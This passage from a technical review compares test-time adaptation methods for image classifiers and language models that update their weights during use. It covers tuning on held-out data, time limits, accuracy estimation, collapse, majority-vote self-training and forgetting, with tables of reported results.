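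This worked well for all six methods that Cygert and colleagues tuned. Settings chosen on ImageNet-C performed as well, or almost as well, on ImageNet-R as the best settings. But the approach failed in the table above, where EATA used settings chosen on CIFAR-100-C and scored 14.6%, below the static network.

The held-out data also has to resemble the stream in length and difficulty. Press and colleagues tuned the strength of EATA's weight penalty, β, on the four held-out corruptions. A value of 100 gave 47.1% accuracy there, compared with 44.0% for the default of 2,000. They then tried both values on the main tests:

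| Penalty strength β | 750,000-image stream | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.7% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 3.8% |
| 2,000 | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |

The weaker penalty was better on the shorter stream but worse on average over the CCC runs, mainly because of the hard runs. Press and colleagues kept the default because it was best on CCC, so they chose this setting on the test benchmark itself. This favoured EATA in the comparison with RDumb.

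The official EATA code also depends on held-out data, though less obviously. Press and colleagues point out that it computes the importance of each weight from 2,000 clean ImageNet validation images. They argue that a method meant to work without the training distribution should not have access to them. ImageNet-C was made from the same set of photographs, so the code also uses clean versions of some test images. In their own experiments, Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the stream instead.

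EATA uses 2,000 ordinary images, which a company that trained its own classifier could easily keep. Someone who has only downloaded the weights may not have them. Comparing EATA with a method that uses no such images also gives EATA an advantage.

### Natural shifts

Synthetic corruptions change every image in a similar way, but many real-world shifts do not. Cygert and colleagues also tested the methods on ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and DomainNet-126, which contains 126 kinds of object in four visual styles. The table gives accuracy with the best settings, chosen using the true labels.

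| Test set | Static | Tent | EATA | SAR | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 18.0% | 31.4% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 38.9% | 43.1% | 41.9% | 39.5% | 40.8% |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.7% | 52.2% | 54.4% | 52.8% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% |

The gains were much smaller on the natural shifts. On DomainNet-126, every method in the table except AdaContrast did worse than the static network, even with the best settings tried. On ImageNetV2, Tent, EATA and SAR gained only about 0.2 points, while AdaContrast and MEMO, which both use altered copies of the test images, gained about four.

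Small batches may explain part of this, because Cygert and colleagues used batches of ten, which give noisy normalization statistics. But *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) also found the difference between synthetic and natural shifts with batches of 64. EATA lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 82.0% to 52.0%, but on ImageNet-R only from 63.8% to 55.7%.

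*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) includes tests on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles. A static network trained on artwork correctly classified 73.8% of real photographs. None of the five methods that adapt to each batch separately, including MEMO and LAME, improved on this score. Their accuracy ranged from 71.5% to 73.8%.

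A plausible reason is that a drawing of a dog differs from a photograph in outline, texture and proportions, differences that new statistics and a few scale and shift weights can't undo.

### When the stream doesn't wait

Most benchmarks pause the stream while a method updates the model. Alfarra and colleagues instead kept images arriving as fast as a static network could classify them. A method that took three times as long could adapt to only one batch in three, and the most recently updated model classified the others without adapting to them.

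Tent took about three times as long as the static network, and MEMO took 54 times as long. DDA, which uses a separate image generator to clean up each input, took 810 times as long. The table gives average error on ImageNet-C. SHOT is an older method that makes each prediction more confident while keeping the predicted classes varied.

| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 82.0% | 82.0% |
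| New normalization statistics | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| CoTTA | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| MEMO | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |

MEMO and DDA missed so much of the stream that they were hardly better than no adaptation. SAR lost its advantage over Tent. EATA stayed the most accurate because it can select which images to skip before computing any gradients.

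The ranking of five methods depended on how fast images arrived. SAR was second best at an eighth of the normal rate or slower, but second worst at half the normal rate or faster. On a CIFAR-10-C stream with runs of the same class, RoTTA had an error of 26.5% when new images were held until it finished adapting. When images arrived at a constant speed, its error was 49.0%, worse than the static network's 43.5%.

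A time limit can also change which learning rate is suitable. On four ImageNet-C corruptions, with the stream running at constant speed, Tent's error was 60.8% with a learning rate of 0.0001 and 55.9% with 0.0004. The higher rate more than offset the missed batches, since the lower rate gave 56.4% even when the stream waited. But the model was reset between corruptions in these runs, so they don't show whether the higher rate would be safe over a long stream. When Alfarra and colleagues ran the corruptions in sequence without resets, missing batches helped Tent and SHOT, probably because fewer updates left them less fitted to the early corruptions.

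*Tempora* runs all nine of its methods with their default settings, so it doesn't examine how a time limit changes the best choice.

### Estimating accuracy during use

If a program could estimate its own accuracy, it could stop or reset when a setting worked badly. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates accuracy using *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The program classifies each image once with the full network and several times with dropout, then counts how often the answers differ.

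The disagreement rate equals the error rate if the network's answers vary as much as they should. Suppose versions of the network with different parts switched off answer "dog" 80% of the time and "cat" 20% of the time on a group of images, and that 80% of those images really are dogs. The chance that a random version is wrong is then

1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32

The chance that two random versions disagree is also 0.32, so the program can estimate the error without knowing which answers are right.

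Collapse breaks this relationship because a collapsed network gives the same wrong answer every time. Lee and colleagues therefore raise the estimate when the predictions concentrate on a few classes:

estimated error = disagreement × (E / E_max)^(−3)

E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is its value when all classes are equally common. If the versions disagree on 10% of images and the predictions are spread evenly across classes, the estimated error is 10%. If E is half of E_max, the same disagreement gives an estimate eight times as high, or 80%.

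Lee and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on one corruption at a time. The estimates were off by an average of 5.1 points on CIFAR-10-C, 8.6 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C. For EATA on CIFAR-100-C, the average error was 20 points. Such estimates are too rough for choosing between two similar learning rates, but they can be used to detect a collapse.

In a further test, the program reset the model when the estimated accuracy kept falling or dropped suddenly. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points, 3.0 more than the best competing approach, which was given the timing of the distribution changes.

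The correction treats concentrated predictions as a sign of failure, so a long run of one class could trigger an unnecessary reset. The adaptive reset that Lim and colleagues proposed in 2026 shares this weakness. They also warn that their measure of concentration becomes unreliable under severe shifts, when the model's predictions are close to random.

To deal with this, their program adjusts some of its own settings during use. It measures φ, the share of images on which the adapted and original networks give different answers, and sets the strength of its weight penalty to φ² times the maximum. If the answers differ on half the images, the penalty has a quarter of its maximum strength. The developer still has to choose that maximum and four other constants, which control when the program resets and how many layers it restores.

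## Present language models that update weights in use

The image classifiers that collapsed trained on their own predictions and kept every change, and their original training had not prepared them for updates. Language models that change weights during use don't all share these conditions. Some designs train the model beforehand to benefit from its own updates. Others, which are much closer to Tent, update a finished model using its own confidence or the agreement among its answers.

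### Designs trained for their own updates

*Test-time-training layers* (TTT layers), which *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* introduced, take the place of attention. The state of each layer is itself a small model f with weights W. For each token x, the layer takes a gradient step on

‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

so f learns to predict one projection of the token, its value, from another, its key. Ordinary training beforehand sets both projections, the starting weights and the step size so that these steps improve next-token prediction. Sun and colleagues had chosen the rotation task by hand in 2020, whereas here training chooses the task.

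Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use the same kind of loss in a memory module that works alongside attention, and add momentum and forgetting:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1})

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

M stands for the memory's weights and S for a running total of recent gradient steps. The network computes η, θ and α from the current token. An α of 0 keeps the whole memory, and an α of 1 clears it. This decay shrinks the memory's weights towards zero, whereas Krause's decay term pulled weights back towards their trained values. Shrinking the memory's weights doesn't erase the model's general knowledge, which is stored in other weights that stay fixed.

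TTT-E2E, the end-to-end method of Tandon and colleagues, is the closest to dynamic evaluation. After about every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step on the ordinary next-token loss. The step changes MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers, in the last quarter of the network. The original training minimizes

(1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

where W_{t−1} are the weights after the updates so far. Ordinary training would use the starting weights W_0 for every token. In a toy network without attention, updates helped only slightly after ordinary training. After the new training, they brought the network almost level with one that had full attention.

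Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, add updates to existing open models. After each chunk of text, their method changes the output matrix of selected MLP layers:

W ← W + η V̂ᵀZ

Z holds the inputs to that matrix, and V̂ is a learned mixture of the tokens that follow each position in the chunk. The model has already read those tokens by the time it updates. The model first needs further training, about 35 billion tokens in the main experiment. The increment doesn't depend on the current value of W, so it doesn't shrink as W comes to fit the text. The increments add up until the program restores the trained weights at the end of the document.

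### Updating a finished model on its own answers

Researchers applied entropy minimization to language models through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), the score is the model's own confidence. This method improved results on mathematics and science questions across several model families. Some of the largest gains are weak evidence of better reasoning, since those models had scored near zero at first because they failed to follow instructions.

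*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) trained a model on a single unlabelled example. Training converged within a few steps, and the results matched or beat those of reinforcement learning on large labelled datasets. One example can't contain much new knowledge, so the updates must mostly have brought out abilities the model already had.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model using agreement among its own responses. For each question, the method samples 64 responses and takes the most common answer as the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if it matches that label and 0 otherwise, and the model trains on 32 of the responses. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on each benchmark's questions for 10 to 80 episodes before the final test on the same questions, which resembles adapting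 to a fixed dataset more than adapting to a stream.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Source of the signal | Weights that move | Do changes outlast a document or session? | Did training anticipate the update? | Longest run without a reset | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | One learned projection of each token, predicted from another | A small model inside each layer | No | Yes | 32,000 tokens | Unstable training without learned starting weights; poor recall in longer texts |
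| Titans | The same, with momentum and forgetting | A memory module | Not reported | Yes | Over 2 million tokens | Worse recall without forgetting; slow decline in a reimplementation |
| TTT-E2E | The true next token when reading, the model's own text when writing | MLP layers in the last quarter of the network | No | Yes | 128,000 tokens | Instability with small batches; almost no recall of planted details |
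| In-Place TTT | Later tokens in the chunk just read | Output matrices of selected MLP layers | No | Yes | 256,000 tokens | Slightly lower score on short texts |
| Confidence | The model's own certainty | Weights of the finished model | Yes, through a whole benchmark | No | A few steps in the one-example version | Overconfidence, named as a risk |
| TTRL | The most common of the model's answers | Weights of the finished model | Yes, through a whole benchmark | No | 80 episodes on one benchmark | Lower scores on a few tests; popular wrong answers reinforced |

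### When the majority is wrong

Rewarding agreement pushes a model in the same direction as Tent. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the first with probability p = σ(z). With enough samples, the majority answer is simply the more probable one. The expected reward is then p if z is positive and 1 − p if z is negative, and its slope with respect to z is

p(1 − p) if z > 0, and −p(1 − p) if z < 0

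Training therefore moves z further from zero. Tent's entropy step has the same sign and differs only by a factor of |z|, and neither expression contains the correct answer.

Taking more votes makes the majority label more accurate only if the model is right more often than not. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time, a majority of three samples is right 65% of the time and a majority of 63 is right about 95% of the time. If it answers correctly 40% of the time, the same votes are right 35% and about 5% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors due to chance variation in the vote from errors due to the model favouring a wrong answer. Extra samples reduce the first kind, but a model that favours the wrong answer then gets the wrong label more reliably. Without outside information,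 a program generally can't tell a decisive wrong majority from a decisive right one.

The paper's method makes smaller adjustments on questions where the vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it addresses only the chance variation.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the resulting cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round. The speech recognizer that kept writing "Bruno" for "Brno" had the same problem. The paper proposes checking answers with an outside tool, which supplies information the votes lack. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong majority can come from a systematic bias, especially on complex problems.

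*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) addresses weak majorities, which can amplify noise. Its method rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and also trains the model away from answers it classifies as wrong. EATA filters out uncertain images for a similar reason, but neither method can remove a mistake that the model makes confidently.

These arguments show that self-agreement can fail, but not that it usually does. After training, the models Zuo and colleagues tested did better than a majority vote of the original model. In one run they followed closely, the majority vote also became more accurate during training, so later labels were better than earlier ones. As with Tent, strengthening correct answers to some questions evidently changed shared weights in ways that helped the model answer others.

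A low starting accuracy is also less of an obstacle here than it was for Tent on house numbers, because when a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote with far fewer than half the samples. But the gains were not universal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

### How far advance training protects a model

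TTT-E2E trains on the true next token as it processes text, which is the strongest reason to expect better results from it. Dynamic evaluation uses the same signal, and it still beat the static model over 100 books joined together.

TTT layers and Titans have no such direct link to the task. Linking keys to values could in principle help prediction as little as recognizing a rotation helped classify airplanes. Earlier training connects this linking to prediction by adjusting the keys, the values and the update rule according to how well the whole network predicts. A 2026 analysis by Liu and colleagues found several behaviours that contradict the usual view that such layers memorize key-value pairs. The layers' benefit may therefore depend less on the inner loss than on how the rest of the network has learned to use the result.

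This selection works only under conditions that resemble training. Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each context length up to 128,000 tokens, so their results don't show how a model performs beyond the length it was trained on. Feng and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, with and without updates, then testing both versions at twice that length.

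| RULER accuracy | 4,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same further training, static | 96.6% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 41.7% |
| In-Place TTT | 96.1% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 43.9% |

Both versions lost more than 30 points on inputs longer than those they were trained on, but the version that updates its weights kept its small lead.

Titans could handle texts further beyond its training length of 4,000 tokens. Behrouz and colleagues hid a number in texts of various lengths and asked each model to retrieve it. With 2,000 tokens, the Titans memory without attention succeeded every time and a model with TTT layers succeeded 60% of the time. With 16,000 tokens, the rates were 80% and 4%. They attribute the difference to momentum and forgetting. In a separate test, removing the forgetting term lowered accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%, a larger drop than removing momentum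 caused. Image networks had also needed old updates to fade, but to prevent collapse rather than a crowded memory.

Limiting which weights can change offers some protection. Tandon and colleagues add a second, fixed MLP layer to each updated block to preserve what the model learned in training. They also freeze the attention and normalization layers, because updating those made training unstable. Steps based on very few tokens were also unstable, because one unusual token could produce a huge gradient. These measures may explain why the updates did not visibly harm recall. In the pass-key test where TTT-E2E scored 6%, a static model with the same attention window scored 7%.

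TTT-E2E can train on the true next token only while it reads existing text. When it generates text, it also trains on its own output after about every 1,000 tokens, which makes its training signal as circular as Tent's. Tandon and colleagues gave it 8,000 tokens from books and had it write another 8,000. Its text was easier for a separate language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to predict than text from a model with full attention, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because repetitive text is also easy to predict and a run of that length includes only about eight updates on the model's own writing.

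### Short runs and discarded changes

Most of the trained designs have taken too few update steps to reveal a slow collapse. At 1,000 tokens per step, TTT-E2E takes about 128 steps over its longest text. EATA without its weight penalty was still improving after that many steps and collapsed much later. TTT layers update every 16 tokens, so they take about 2,000 steps over 32,000 tokens, but the models tested were small and restarted for each sequence.

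Restoring the weights after each document prevents a collapse that would take 10,000 steps to develop. The model can still fail within a single document, as when a high learning rate ruined a diffusion model within one book, but the damage ends when the weights are restored. Resetting therefore protects better than any of the penalties that researchers tried on image streams, provided that documents are short compared with the time a collapse takes.

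Resetting the weights also discards anything the model might have kept for later, and researchers clearly want models to keep what they learn. Zuo and colleagues write of "unbounded lifelong learning", and Feng and colleagues present their method as a step towards continual learning. A model that kept its changes for months would have the same problem as a camera with no obvious moment to reset. Of the language-model results above, only dynamic evaluation on joined books covers that case, and the image results suggest that success over a short run is a poor guide to success over a long one.

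### Direct tests of stability and forgetting

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, reimplemented Titans because the original code was not available and the description left several choices open. They kept updating the memory on news articles while the rest of the network stayed frozen. Accuracy barely moved for 50 passes and then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen layers, which produce the keys and values, no longer suited the changed memory. Test-time training on images had a similar problem when features moved away from a fixed classifier. Their Titans model filled in only about 5.5% of hidden words correctly, so the result is weak evidence of how a large Titans model would behave.

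Forgetting depends on what a model trains on as well as how far its weights move. In Saka's tests, writing 30 facts into Qwen3-4B badly damaged its mathematics. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B first made judgments with a rule in its prompt, then trained to make the same judgments without the rule. Its weights moved further than Qwen3-4B's had, but its mathematics score changed by only 1 to 1.5 points. The comparison is uneven because the larger model received one write and the smaller model received 30.

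This gentler training could also do damage. With a learning rate four times as high, the model learned its rule almost perfectly, but its score for following a different rule in its prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. A mathematics test alone might have missed this decline.

Zuo and colleagues found no forgetting in their tests of TTRL. After training on one benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the others. But these were all reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, and the model did not work through them in sequence without a reset. Wang and colleagues treat forgetting over long runs as a problem and add a cache to reduce it. They also cite He and colleagues (2026), who document collapse in this kind of training.

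The experiments on Titans, TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT don't include text written to corrupt the updates. Attacks on image classifiers suggest that the danger would lie in many users sharing one adapting model, since text from one user could alter the answers given to the rest. If the weights return to their trained values after each document, malicious text can affect only the document that contains it, and a static model would read that text too. Tandon and colleagues suggest training a model on a filtered or rephrased version of what it reads, which might screen out some bad input, but they leave this for future work.

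### Public use

Code for TTT layers, TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT and TTRL is public. The papers present these methods, and Titans, as research and do not describe a public service that uses them. At least one prominent system has updated its weights in use. According to Tandon and colleagues, AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier variants of each test problem and trained on them.

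The open models Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 already use a form of linear attention closely related to TTT layers. It also takes gradient steps, but these change only a temporary state, so the models count as static here. The distinction is not sharp, because *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* also describes the changing weights of its layers as a hidden state.
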